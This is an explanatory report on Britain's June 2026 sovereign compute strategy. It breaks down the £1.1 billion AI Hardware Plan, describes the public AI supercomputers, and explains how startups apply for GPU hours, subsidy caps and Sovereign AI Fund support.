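# The UK's sovereign compute strategy for AI startups, June 2026

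## What public AI computing did Britain have before June 2026?

By June 2026, the British state had been building public AI computers for about two and a half years and offering startups large amounts of time on them for about three months. On 8 June, in *Prime Minister's speech at London Tech Week 2026*, then prime minister Keir Starmer announced a strategy to develop "sovereign compute capability", with about £400 million to buy specialist AI chips. *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), published the same day, includes that purchase in a £1.1 billion programme of public and private money for chips, a new supercomputer, skills and investment in young firms.

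### Compute, and why a startup runs short of it

"Compute" means processing power, usually supplied by chips in a data centre. The most important chips for AI are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first designed them to draw images, which requires many small calculations at the same time, and AI models need much the same kind of arithmetic. British public bodies award time on these chips in GPU hours. One GPU hour is one GPU used for one hour, so a firm that runs 100 GPUs continuously for ten days uses 24,000 GPU hours.

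AI firms need that time for training and inference. To train a model, a computer works through a large body of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. A big training run can occupy hundreds or thousands of linked chips for weeks. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests. Each answer costs little, but the total rises with the number of customers. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) projected that inference would eventually make up most of the demand for AI computing.

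A young company has to pay to train its models before it has a product to sell. Isambard-AI, the largest public machine, cost £225 million, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. It has 5,448 chips, so the whole facility cost about £41,000 per chip. At that rate, 500 chips would cost a startup about £20 million. Renting from a cloud company spreads the cost but doesn't remove it, and the startup has to pay again if a training run fails.

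An AI startup that builds an application on somebody else's model can buy inference by the request and may never need a supercomputer. The startups that run short of compute are those that train their own models or need large simulations. Sovereign AI's *Investment beyond the cash* (2026), a pitch to founders from the state's investment fund, argues that compute determines how fast such teams can iterate and where they locate. The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* claims that many startups go abroad to scale. That is plausible, but both bodies have an interest in the argument and neither gives a count of the firms that left.

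### The machines in Bristol and Cambridge

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is the UK's group of publicly funded AI supercomputers. Researchers and small and medium-sized firms can apply to use it free of charge. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set it up with UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, and ministers confirmed the funding in late 2023. At that time, the largest GPU machines open to British researchers each had a few hundred older-generation chips.

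Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, greatly expanded Britain's public AI computing. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 "superchips", each of which combines a GPU with a general-purpose processor. The university says the project went from concept to operation in under two years, while machines of this size usually take three to five. A few early users ran pilot work on a first phase in late 2024. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, switched on the full system on 17 July 2025, and ordinary users gained access in August. In November it ranked eleventh in the world on the TOP500 list of supercomputers.

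Isambard-AI delivers over 21 "AI exaFLOPS", the unit the government also uses for its main target. One AI exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second, at the low precision that suffices for AI. Isambard-AI does about a hundredth as many of the higher-precision calculations used in conventional scientific computing, so figures in AI exaFLOPS are not directly comparable with ordinary supercomputer ratings.

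Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, is the smaller of the two original machines, with 1,024 Intel GPUs. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the junior minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), reported that about 400 chips were available to early users in July 2024 and that the full machine was in service when the AIRR launched a year later. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, the official guidance for applicants, puts total investment in Isambard-AI and Dawn at roughly £350 million by 2030. That total includes spending still to come, so subtracting Bristol's £225 million from it does not give the cost of Dawn.

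The third machine, Zenith, began as an upgrade to Dawn. In January 2026, ministers promised £36 million to raise AIRR capacity at Cambridge sixfold by the spring, using AMD's MI355X chips (UK government, *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*). Zenith officially launched on 10 June, two days after Starmer's speech (Munson, 2026, *DSIT Minister attends launch of Cambridge Zenith AI Supercomputer*), but it was not yet ready for general use. The University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide* gives August 2026 as the start of early access. The guide lists eight GPUs in each node (one of the separate computers that make up Zenith) but not the number of nodes, so the total chip count is unclear. A second public programme, for general scientific computing, shares the funding and presumably some of the machine's time.

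On the day of the speech, a startup looking for public computing had Isambard-AI and Dawn. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* now lists Isambard-AI and Zenith, rather than Dawn, as the machines on which users get computing time.

### The policy, from January 2025 to May 2026

**The AI Opportunities Action Plan (January 2025).** Soon after the 2024 election, the new Labour government asked Matt Clifford, a technology investor, for a national AI plan. His *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (Clifford, 2025) recommended expanding the AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030, partly so that academics and startups could train models. He expected publicly controlled computing to remain the smallest part of the country's supply and warned against spreading it thinly. Ministers agreed in a formal response, also titled *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (UK government, 2025). They promised to build a new facility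 that would double the AIRR, and to settle on a site and suppliers that year.

For startups, this was mostly a statement of intent. Clifford had left open when the state should give computing time away and when it should charge for it, and nobody had yet reserved a share of the machines for startups.

Kyle published the Compute Roadmap in July 2025, on the day he switched on Isambard-AI. It committed over £1 billion to take the AIRR from 21 to 420 AI exaFLOPS by 2030. Isambard-AI alone delivers about 21, so Dawn adds little to the starting figure. Spending was to build up slowly, passing £300 million a year only in 2029. GPU hours would rise less than twentyfold, because newer chips do more in each hour. Clifford had similarly said that better hardware would keep the cost well below twenty times the original.

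The UK government acknowledged in the Roadmap that the public machines it had inherited were routinely oversubscribed and that access was "often closed to new entrants". It responded by guaranteeing computing time to two bodies inside DSIT: the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangers, and the new Sovereign AI Unit. The unit had up to £500 million to support British AI companies and could pass its computing time on to the firms it sponsored.

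That guarantee was for later, though. At the launch, small firms could apply for up to 20,000 GPU hours over three months, and first-time users for up to 10,000, according to the UK government's guidance for applicants, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* (2025). The larger allocation equals about nine GPUs running day and night, on a system with more than six thousand. That was enough for a company to test an idea, but not to train a large model. A later competition offered up to 150,000 hours, but it closed in January 2026.

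The next measure, in November 2025, was the government's first pledge to buy chips, and it helped a different group of startups, those that design them. *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal* (Narayan, 2025), a letter to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee, committed up to £100 million to buy AI chips for public supercomputers once a company's product reached a set level of performance. Ministers called this an advance market commitment, a promise to buy something not yet on the market. The aim was to give British chip designers a first customer.

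The pledge did not help firms short of computing time in the near term, because the chips were not yet finished products. The same letter also opened a process to spend up to £250 million on more computing for researchers and startups. Six months later, Sovereign AI was still advertising £250 million of cloud credits, probably the same money, as coming "later this year".

In March 2026, DSIT opened the AIRR to startups on a larger scale through the Sovereign AI Unit. Small firms had been able to apply since July 2025, but they could now seek allocations large enough for serious training. Digital Watch's *UK opens supercomputing access to boost AI startups* valued the access at about £20 million a year, but overstated the change by describing the machines as previously reserved for frontier research. The offer still consisted only of computing time, so startups could not use it to pay salaries.

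The Sovereign AI Fund, a £500 million state programme run by the Sovereign AI Unit, opened on 16 April 2026. It works somewhat like a venture capital firm, buying shares in young AI companies in the hope that they grow, but it can also give them time on national supercomputers. In the UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, ministers offered up to 1 million GPU hours per startup, visa decisions within one working day, and help finding data and public contracts. They set aside £282 million of the programme for research and development support, including grants for new datasets.

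A million GPU hours is fifty times the limit for small firms the previous summer. It equals about 114 chips running continuously for a year, or roughly 2 per cent of Isambard-AI's capacity. The first awards went to seven companies. Callosum, a London software firm, received investment, and the other six received computing time. In return, several of the six gave the state an option to invest later. The Fund was in talks with about 30 more companies.

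The launch did not add any computers. Eleven days later, Narayan gave Parliament the April 2026 chip counts for the two machines, 5,448 and 1,024, the same as in July 2025. The Fund's startups shared these chips with the universities, the AI Security Institute and every small firm that applied through the ordinary routes. Clifford had wanted the expansion to start within six months, but fifteen months on, the extra capacity at Cambridge was still being installed.

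Other parts of the offer were also unfinished. In May, Sovereign AI told founders that the government would be an early customer for their products, but it was still designing the scheme and asking founders for ideas. The government had not yet spent the £100 million for British chips and did not expect to choose suppliers until the summer. Every AI chip in Isambard-AI, Dawn and the half-finished Zenith came from Nvidia, Intel or AMD, all American companies.

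## What did Starmer announce, and how is the money made up?

Starmer spent only a few sentences of his London Tech Week speech on computing. Most of the speech dealt with jobs, skills, online safety and the general case for backing British technology firms. He brought up computing while discussing public procurement. He argued that government should be a partner to innovative firms as well as their regulator, and gave the new sovereign compute strategy as an example.

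Starmer announced three measures. The government would buy about £400 million of specialist AI chips, which he called a "generational opportunity" for some of the most promising startups. It would also enlarge its testbed for AI computing systems and support British startups through a "multi-billion pound infrastructure programme", which he did not identify. In the published text he mentions neither a new supercomputer nor the £1.1 billion. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, announced both later that day when she launched the AI Hardware Plan.

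The Plan helps identify the testbed and infrastructure programme that Starmer mentioned. The testbed is the Scaling Inference Lab, where companies can build new hardware into complete systems and measure how well it runs trained AI models. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a state funder of ambitious research, announced £50 million for the lab in February. The infrastructure programme is probably the National Cloud Infrastructure Programme, a large public purchase of cloud computing. The UK government says it will give British hardware firms opportunities to sell into that programme, but does not say how large their share will be.

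### No separate strategy document

The press soon called the policy a "sovereign compute strategy", but no strategy document seems to exist. Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* makes it sound as though Starmer had published one, as ministers had done with the Compute Roadmap a year before.

The UK government's web page for the Hardware Plan has one document, dated 8 June, with no later additions. Two days after the speech, ministers published the UK government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* (2026), a progress report on a year of technology policy. It lists the Hardware Plan, the supercomputer and the chip purchase, but no compute strategy. In July, DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice to organisations that might host the supercomputer, traced the project to the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Hardware Plan.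 Also in July, the House of Lords Library (2026) concluded that Britain had tried to build sovereign capabilities in areas such as AI but had not pursued an explicit strategy of digital and technological sovereignty.

The "strategy" in the speech was therefore most likely the Hardware Plan. The details come from the speech, the Plan and its accompanying press release, the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*.

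### The £1.1 billion

Five items in the Plan add up to the headline figure.

| Item | Amount | What the amount includes | New on 8 June 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer for the AIRR | £750m | £400m for specialist chips | New project, but probably money promised in 2025; £100m of the chip purchase dates from November 2025 |
| British Business Bank investment in a Playground Global fund | Up to £150m | | Yes, subject to final checks |
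| AI hardware innovation | £120m | At least £20m for the Scaling Inference Lab | Announced as new; ARIA's earlier £50m for the lab is separate |
| Skills | £80m | £48m semiconductor skills programme, £20m for PhD students, £12m doctoral training centre | £45m new |
| Hardware security research | £18m | | Yes |
| **Total** | **£1,118m** | | |

The £1.1 billion strategy already includes Starmer's £400 million for chips, which is part of the supercomputer's budget. The Reuters report *UK sets out $1.5 billion AI hardware plan with supercomputer, chip funding* (Sandle, Tabahriti and Young, 2026) says the strategy "builds on" the £400 million, which could wrongly suggest a total of £1.5 billion.

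DSIT's July notice gives the fullest breakdown of the £750 million. Of this, £150 million is for the advance market commitment and £250 million is for a later purchase of other specialised hardware. The remaining £350 million has to cover equipment from established suppliers, the data centre and its supporting infrastructure. Running costs may need money beyond the £750 million.

It is unclear how much of the £750 million was new. The press release describes it as new, but DSIT describes the machine as a continuation of the AIRR expansion, for which ministers had already promised over £1 billion in 2025. Two other parts of the expansion have known prices. Zenith cost £36 million, and a notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, puts a cloud computing contract for the AIRR at an estimated £250 million including VAT. Adding the £750 million brings the total to £1,036 million,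 which fits "over £1 billion" well. This reconstruction is unofficial, but it suggests that the June announcement mostly allocated money the government had already promised.

If that is right, about £333 million of the £1,118 million was new. Up to £150 million of this is an investment by the British Business Bank, a state-owned development bank, in a fund for British AI hardware companies. It would be the bank's largest commitment to a single fund. The fund's manager will be Playground Global, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm whose partners include Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel. The bank will own a stake in the fund, so it may get its money back or make a profit. In June the deal still depended on due diligence and legal negotiations. Ministers had already expanded the bank's total capital to £25.6 billion, so the investment need not mean extra public spending.

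The skills funding also mixes old and new money, but the press release shows the split more clearly, giving £45 million of the £80 million total as new support. The doctoral training centre and the PhD scheme account for £32 million of the new money, which leaves about £13 million to expand an existing programme. That programme funds undergraduate bursaries, among other things, and the number of bursaries is due to rise from 300 in 2025–26 to 500 in 2027–28.

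The Plan describes the £1.1 billion as "public and private investment", but five public commitments account for the whole sum. Private investors may join the Playground fund, but their money would be additional. The Sovereign AI Fund is also outside the total, although the Plan lists it as a source of support for chip companies. DSIT told Raconteur that the Plan and the Sovereign AI Unit would operate in parallel.

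### Two supercomputers at £750 million each

Britain is planning two public supercomputers, each with a headline price of £750 million. Within a day of the speech, trade journalist Blackman (2026) treated them as one in *UK pumps money into sovereign AI*, placing the Hardware Plan's machine in Edinburgh.

The £1.1 billion excludes the Edinburgh supercomputer, for which ministers announced up to £750 million in June 2025 (UK government, *Scotland to host UK's national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment*). The following month, in a written answer to Parliament, the science minister listed £1 billion for the AIRR expansion and "up to a further £750m" for Edinburgh (Vallance, 2025, *University of Edinburgh*). The June 2026 press release also describes Edinburgh as an addition to the Hardware Plan, and *UK Sovereign AI*, an account of the week by a member of the Isambard-AI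 staff, calls it a "second, separate £750m" (Hazell, 2026).

The Edinburgh machine, officially the Next National Supercomputing Service, will replace ARCHER2, the university's current national machine for science, and will run high-precision modelling and simulation in fields such as climate and advanced materials. The AIRR machine is for AI. It will be heterogeneous, combining several kinds of chip and giving each the tasks that suit it. DSIT wants a core of established hardware, surrounded by modules of newer chips designed for inference, with software to divide the work between them. DSIT may add a quantum computer later.

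They also have different owners and timetables. UKRI will own the Edinburgh hardware and began sounding out suppliers in October 2025 (UKRI, 2025). Its budget for the hardware was £300 million to £330 million, less than half of the £750 million. In July 2026, UKRI abandoned the planned open tender, saying that national security exempted the contract from the usual procurement rules (UKRI, 2026).

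The AIRR machine did not yet have a site. DSIT gave possible hosts until 10 August to come forward, and considered only British organisations with experience of running large national computers. Edinburgh appears to meet that test, so it could probably seek the second machine too. DSIT wanted the first part to open in early 2028 with up to 10 megawatts of power, and the full service to follow in the 2029–30 financial year with 20 to 30 megawatts. The usual "due in 2030" refers to the full service.

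### Help for chip makers and help for chip users

Computer Weekly described the policy as support for "homegrown" AI startups. That phrase covers both chip designers, which need development money and a first customer, and firms that train AI models, which need time on working chips, whoever made them.

Most of the Plan's direct support for companies goes to hardware firms. The UK government names several of them. Fractile and Olix design inference chips and have each raised $220 million. Lumai, in Oxford, is developing processors that calculate with light, and Oriole Networks uses light to move data between chips. Firms like these can seek development grants, test their products at the Scaling Inference Lab, raise money from the Playground fund and compete to supply the supercomputer. An Oriole spokesman told Raconteur that the important change was government becoming a customer as well as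 an investor.

Sandle and colleagues reported that the £150 million of inference chips would come from British firms, but the UK government said only that such firms were "well placed to compete", which does not guarantee any of them a sale. Ministers eventually chose three British companies for support in December, according to the UK government's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026).

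For firms short of GPU hours, the main benefit is the £750 million machine, which they won't be able to use until at least 2028. Only the doubling of AIRR time for firms backed by the Sovereign AI Fund could help sooner. The press release presents this as an extra without giving its cost, so it is not among the five items in the £1.1 billion.

The first £150 million of chips will be for inference, which should help companies that want to test or run a finished model. Training will presumably depend more on the established hardware at the machine's core, which has to come out of the £350 million that also pays for the data centre. DSIT expects users to train models on the system but has not said how much of the capacity will suit that work, so it is not yet clear how many training runs the £750 million will buy.

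A few companies belong to both groups. Callosum, the Sovereign AI Fund's first investment, writes software that lets AI models run across different types of chip. It benefits if public machines become more varied, and it needs access to varied machines to develop its product. For most startups, though, a large order for new British chips and a large allocation of computing time are separate kinds of help, and the June package contained much more detail about the chip order.

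### The private pledges from AMD and Nebius

Two companies announced investments on the day of the speech that are not part of the £1.1 billion. AMD (2026) said it would invest up to £2 billion in Britain over five years. Nebius (2026), which rents out computing power for AI, said it was investing about £1.7 billion in three new installations of Nvidia hardware.

AMD's pledge covers computing, research and training, but AMD did not say in its announcement how much will go to each. The pledge includes a research partnership with Imperial College London and work with Oriole at the Scaling Inference Lab. AMD also describes its role in two supercomputers at Cambridge, Zenith and Sunrise, the second of which is for fusion research. The state is paying for both, with AMD as a supplier, so they add to public compute and their cost is not part of AMD's investment.

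Nebius is adding its own computing capacity. It expects its installations to draw 65 megawatts when fully running in 2027. That is more than twice the power planned for the complete AIRR machine, and about two years earlier. Megawatts measure electricity, not useful calculations, but the comparison gives a fair idea of relative scale. British startups will be able to rent this capacity, so it adds to the country's supply, but it is not public compute. Nebius owns the equipment, chooses its customers and charges them, whereas the AIRR is free to the firms it accepts and DSIT sets the rules on who may use it.

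By the end of the week, the UK government's *Britain powers ahead on AI with billions of pounds of new investment* put the total of new pledges at more than £6 billion. That total is a poor guide to computing capacity because it includes over £1 billion from Amazon for a warehouse in Northampton and another planned in Kettering, as well as £265 million from Eros Innovation, partly for film productions.

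Some of it is also public money. The list includes the Playground fund, which has £150 million from the state-owned British Business Bank, so adding the £6 billion to the £1.1 billion counts that £150 million twice. It also includes £260 million raised by Oxford Quantum Circuits, a quantum computing company, £100 million of which came from the same bank.

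## How does a startup get time on the public supercomputers?

In its June package, the UK government promised some startups more computing time but did not give them a new way to apply for it. The Hardware Plan sets no access rules. Startups still use the ordinary AIRR routes or go through the Sovereign AI Fund. UKRI runs the ordinary routes with the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), which has taken over much of DSIT's work.

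In early December 2026, a startup could apply through Rapid Access or Gateway, the only two routes on the UK government's current list. Every route with awards of 50,000 GPU hours or more had closed.

| Route | GPU hours per project | Time to use them | Who assesses applications | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid Access | Up to 20,000 | 3 months | A UKRI or BIST official | Open |
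| Gateway | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | A UKRI or BIST official, then a partly random draw | Open |
| Innovator | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months | Two expert reviewers, then a partly random draw | Closed 16 January 2026 |
| AI open access call | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | Other applicants, then a partly random draw | Closed 17 July 2026 |
| Sovereign AI compute offer | Up to 1 million | Not stated | The Sovereign AI Fund | Initial round closed |

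### Rapid Access and Gateway

Rapid Access is for small and medium-sized firms developing an AI product they have not yet launched. The applicant registers on the AIRRPortal, the online system for the UKRI routes, and fills in a form about the project, the team and the machine it wants (Isambard-AI or Zenith). It also uploads two documents. One covers the company, the project's costs and any earlier subsidies, and the other answers the questions officials use to judge the application.

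One member of the UKRI and BIST team then carries out a "light touch" review, according to UKRI's guidance for this route, *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. The reviewer checks that the project is within the AIRR's scope, that access would add value to it, and that the firm's compliance information raises no concerns. UKRI describes no ranking or ballot, so a firm that passes these checks can presumably expect an award while there is capacity.

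UKRI aims to review applications every week and to give successful firms access within two weeks of applying. In older guidance, last updated in November 2025, its targets were monthly reviews and a wait of up to two months.

A successful applicant receives an offer letter, completes an equality monitoring form and gets a link to the project. Applicants can ask for a start date up to a month after they apply, but they cannot postpone the start once they have the award. UKRI grants extensions only in exceptional circumstances. It therefore makes sense to apply when the data and code are ready, because a month spent cleaning data would use up a third of the project's time.

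Twenty thousand GPU hours would run 256 GPUs for just over three days, if the operators allowed a job that large. A firm that has used more than 90 per cent of its hours can ask once for 50 per cent more, for a total of 30,000. UKRI doesn't limit the number of applications from one organisation, so a startup could in principle win four Rapid Access awards in a row, each with a top-up, and have 120,000 hours in a year, which is less than an eighth of the Sovereign AI Fund's maximum. But UKRI might object to several awards for what is really one project.

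Gateway offers half as much time and usually takes longer, so most startups with a product in development have little reason to choose it. It suits teams that are new to supercomputing, testing a new algorithm, or measuring how well a program runs before applying for more time. Universities and large companies can apply too.

Officials sort Gateway applications into three tiers based on how novel the use of AI is, what the project will produce and how well it fits government priorities. Every two weeks, UKRI shares out the available hours, starting with the top tier. If there aren't enough hours, it chooses partly at random and gives priority to applicants who have not used the AIRR before. Middle-tier projects may get some of the remaining hours, again partly at random.

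UKRI expects successful Gateway applicants to wait about a month for access. It does not carry unsuccessful applications over to the next batch. It also rejects Gateway applications that contain web links and tells applicants not to use Gmail addresses, which could cause problems for a very young company.

### Larger awards through UKRI

Startups that wanted more time from UKRI had to wait for one of its occasional competitions. UKRI expected applicants to the Innovator route to have used a Gateway award first. Newcomers could apply, but UKRI treated their first month as a trial and held back part of the award until they showed that their work was feasible at scale. Two reviewers from the AI and high-performance computing community assessed each proposal.

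Businesses could also apply to the UK government's earlier AI for Science call, which offered awards of 200,000 to 1 million hours. The government's later *AI open access call*, which closed in July 2026, combined that call's science priorities with much of the Innovator route's scope.

The open access call was the most generous of the UKRI competitions. Its maximum award was 1.4 million GPU hours, enough to run 160 GPUs continuously for a year. The total budget was about 8 million hours, so five awards of that size would have used most of it. All of the time was on Isambard-AI. The priority fields were materials, fusion, medicine, engineering biology, quantum technology and AI for scientific discovery. The last included early-stage AI products, so a startup did not necessarily need a laboratory to qualify.

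Applicants to the open access call assessed one another's proposals, a method known as distributed peer review. Each applicant had to rate and comment on up to five proposals, and anyone who missed the review deadline lost their chance of an award. This method spares UKRI from finding a large panel of outside experts and helps explain the fast timetable. The earliest projects could start on 24 August, 38 days after applications closed.

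Distributed review tempts applicants to mark down their rivals. UKRI addressed this by dividing applicants into pools with separate budgets and arranging the reviews so that reviewers' scores could not affect the ranking of their own proposals. This removes the direct incentive to cheat, but a startup's plans could still reach a commercial competitor in another pool, which may deter some firms from applying.

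UKRI then sorted the proposals into three tiers, much as it does for Gateway. Suppose one pool had 2 million hours to award. If its top-tier projects needed 1.5 million, all of them could go ahead. If the middle-tier projects needed 3 million, a partly random draw could decide which of them shared the remaining 500,000. The case for a draw is that reviewers can usually separate strong proposals from weak ones but often can't rank the strong ones reliably. Only proposals above a quality threshold entered the draw, and officials from UKRI and BIST made the final decision.

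Firms with large awards were also less certain of when they could use them. UKRI set usage quotas over the life of each project, and UKRI and BIST reserved the right to pause access for high-priority projects and "urgent national requirements". They promised as much notice as possible and help with rescheduling. A team that regularly saves its model during training can restart from the last saved version, so a pause would mostly delay its work. The delay could still be serious for a startup with a few months of cash left. The Rapid Access and Gateway guidance contains no similar clause, although the terms in the offer letter might.

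A firm could use a small route, such as Rapid Access, to prepare for the next large competition. Reviewers in the open access call looked for previous use of GPUs and evidence that the research could not progress without more of them, and a well-documented Rapid Access project would provide both.

### What the free hours cost a company

UKRI does not charge for computing time, but it caps the value of the compute at a percentage of the project's total eligible costs, and the company has to fund the rest. It sets the cap because free computing is a subsidy, and the Subsidy Control Act 2022 requires public bodies to keep subsidies proportionate.

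The percentage cap depends on the size of the firm and the type of work. It is higher for feasibility studies and industrial research, where a firm looks for new knowledge, than for experimental development, where it uses existing knowledge to build or improve a product. The table below applies the caps to a Rapid Access award of 20,000 GPU hours, worth £80,000 at an illustrative £4 an hour.

| Firm and type of work | Most that free compute can cover | Total project costs needed | Firm's own share |
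|---|---|---|---|
| Micro or small firm, research | 70% | £114,000 | £34,000 |
| Medium-sized firm, research | 60% | £133,000 | £53,000 |
| Micro or small firm, experimental development | 45% | £178,000 | £98,000 |
| Medium-sized firm, experimental development | 35% | £229,000 | £149,000 |

The total is the value of the compute divided by the cap. For a small firm doing experimental development, that is £80,000 divided by 0.45, or about £178,000, of which the firm must find £98,000. The same firm would need only £34,000 if its project counted as industrial research. Rapid Access is meant for products on their way to market, so many of its projects probably fall under the lower cap. Large companies, which can apply to Gateway but not Rapid Access, face caps of 50 per cent for research and 25 per cent for experimental development.

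The firm has to show that it is spending its share on the project, rather than paying it to UKRI. UKRI particularly welcomes spending on software development and AI training for staff. Five engineers who each cost £80,000 a year would account for £100,000 over three months, enough to support the full 20,000 hours. A startup with two such engineers and no other costs would spend £40,000, which would support only about 8,200 hours under the 45 per cent cap.

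These sums assume a price of £4 per GPU hour, because UKRI's guidance for applicants doesn't include one. Spreading Isambard-AI's £225 million cost over five years of constant use gives about 94p per GPU hour, before electricity and staff. At that price, the small firm's £98,000 would fall to about £23,000. But subsidy calculations generally start from what a company would have paid on the market, so a commercial rate seems more likely.

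The maximum award in the open access call, 1.4 million hours, would be worth £5.6 million at £4 an hour. To receive it, a small firm would have needed to contribute £2.4 million itself for industrial research, or £6.8 million for experimental development. Universities did not have to contribute anything, so in practice the largest awards were much easier for them to reach.

### The Sovereign AI Fund's offer

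The Fund chooses companies itself, without peer review or a ballot. A startup first completed an expression-of-interest form describing its project and how much compute it needed, according to the startup news site 150sec. The Fund then invited promising applicants to go through UKRI's formal onboarding and compliance process.

Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* lists the Fund's four criteria: strategic relevance to British capability, a route to growth, technical quality and ambition, and a real need for compute. The growth criterion makes the decision more like an investor's than a research council's. A sound project from a company unlikely to grow could do well with UKRI and still be turned down by the Fund. The Fund also carries out due diligence and expects firms to comply with UK copyright law, which is an issue for companies that train models on other people's text or images.

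In April, ministers said the Fund would assess applications on a rolling basis. It had received more than 200 by June, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). By September, it had closed the round. In late November, Sovereign AI called this the "initial round", which suggests another will follow, but it gave no date. It had also removed the 1-million-hour maximum from its website, so the next offer may differ. For now, the extra time announced in June seems to be available only to firms that had already applied.

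Startups had to choose between the Fund and the open access call, because officials would not consider an applicant for both. The open access call had the higher maximum, but it favoured scientific work and required a contribution from the firm. The Fund was open to a wider range of AI businesses and advertised "fully funded" access.

"Fully funded" means that the startup doesn't pay for its GPU hours, as on the UKRI routes, but it may still have to match the subsidy with its own spending. Sovereign AI lists no matching requirement. However, UKRI says that all AIRR awards must comply with the Subsidy Control Act, and the Fund's startups go through UKRI's compliance process. The Fund may rely on a different provision of the Act, or it may apply limits that it does not advertise. A founder would need to know whether matching or other limits apply before budgeting for a million hours.

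Several of the first six companies to receive compute from the Fund gave the state a right of first refusal on later investment, according to the UK government and Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”* (2026). Ministers have not named those companies or published the terms.

A right of first refusal lets the Fund buy shares in a later funding round before the company offers them to anyone else. If a startup used its free hours to train a successful model and then tried to raise £10 million, it would first have to offer the Fund whatever part of the round the agreement covered. If the Fund declined, the startup could offer those shares to other investors.

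The government set the condition because it thinks the public should share in the value created with national resources. The right gives the state only a chance to do so, because the Fund still has to pay for its shares, presumably at the same price as other investors, and the public gains only if those shares rise in value. If the Fund never invests, the company owes nothing for the computing time.

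This arrangement is fairly favourable to the startup, which gives up no shares when it receives the compute and may gain a willing investor for its next round. The drawback will probably come later, because other investors may hesitate to spend time on a deal if the state could take their place. How much that matters depends on the unpublished terms, especially how large a stake the Fund can claim and how quickly it must decide. Under UKRI's guidance, its own awards carry no investment rights.

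### The promised cloud credits

Cloud credits would let startups rent commercial machines at public expense instead of waiting for time on the supercomputers in Bristol or Cambridge. The £250 million programme that Sovereign AI had advertised in May did not seem to have started by early December, although ministers had run a small pilot.

The credits would almost certainly come through the AIRR cloud contract. DSIT's *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute* (2026), a February notice to suppliers, described a plan to hire one company to manage the whole service. That company would buy capacity from several cloud providers and connect it to the AIRRPortal, so that users could apply in one place. The contract would also pay for user support, security, management and VAT, so the computing itself would be worth less than £250 million. Small firms would share the computing with researchers and public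 bodies.

DSIT had already delayed the start date from 18 May 2026, given in an earlier notice on Find a Tender, to 23 June in the February notice. At the end of April, officials were still buying specialist advice for an "upcoming" cloud procurement, according to Contracts Finder's *AIRR Programme Lead and Design* (2026), so a June start was very unlikely.

DSIT's *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute* (2025) lists notices from September 2025 to February 2026, but none is a tender or an award. DSIT may still have held the competition, because it planned to limit it to suppliers already on a government framework and could do that without an open tender. But no winning supplier seems to have been announced.

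The pilot was open to applications from 17 to 24 July. Small and medium-sized firms could each apply for up to £400,000 of credits, and BIST aimed to select about 20 projects, according to the UK government's *Cloud access call*. At £4 per GPU hour, £400,000 buys 100,000 hours, five times a Rapid Access award. Applicants could name a preferred cloud provider. The Hartree Centre, a public body that helps businesses use advanced computing, was to distribute the credits and lend software engineers to projects that needed them.

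BIST planned to score applications on national benefit, likely impact, the difference public support would make, and the team's ability to deliver. If demand was too high, it would filter applications on national benefit and ability to deliver, then hold a ballot. Eligible firms that lost the ballot would go on a reserve list for any future round, whereas unsuccessful Gateway applicants have to start again.

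Even if all 20 projects received the maximum, the pilot would cost £8 million, about 3 per cent of the promised £250 million. BIST did not say whether the money came from that budget. It said further rounds might follow, but in early December startups had nowhere to apply for public cloud credits.

The Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026) announced on 8 December that Amazon Web Services would provide up to £25 million of cloud computing credits to British chip design companies. This private support is separate from the AIRR and the £250 million. It could help chip designers run the large simulations needed to check a design before manufacture, but it offers nothing to startups that train AI models and do not design chips. The Cabinet Office gave no application process or limit per company, so it was too early to tell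 how many firms would benefit.

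## Which firms qualify, and what counts as homegrown?

The published rules for public computing time in Britain mostly concern where a company is registered and where it does its research. A startup can qualify without being British-owned or headquartered there.

### The eligibility tests

| Route | Who can apply | Limit on company size |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI compute offer (initial round closed) | Startups with "substantive" AI research and development in the UK | No figure given |
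| Rapid Access | UK-registered businesses | Micro, small or medium-sized |
| Gateway | UK-based researchers in universities, companies and other organisations | None |
| AI open access call (closed) | UK-based researchers and AI developers | None |

The UK government also requires every AIRR project to take place in the UK and to aim to benefit the UK. The second requirement is loose, since almost any product British customers might buy would arguably meet it.

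UKRI asks Rapid Access applicants for a registration number from Companies House, the register of British companies. Registration is weak evidence of who controls a business, because anyone can set up a UK company online for a modest fee, and its directors and shareholders can all live abroad. The size limit probably excludes most subsidiaries of large foreign groups, but a small startup with an American parent could meet it.

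The Sovereign AI Fund's test is vaguer but probably harder to meet. Sovereign AI says applicants must "demonstrate substantive AI research and development activity in the United Kingdom", but sets no minimum number of researchers or share of spending. Presumably a company with one engineer in London would fail and one with 20 would pass.

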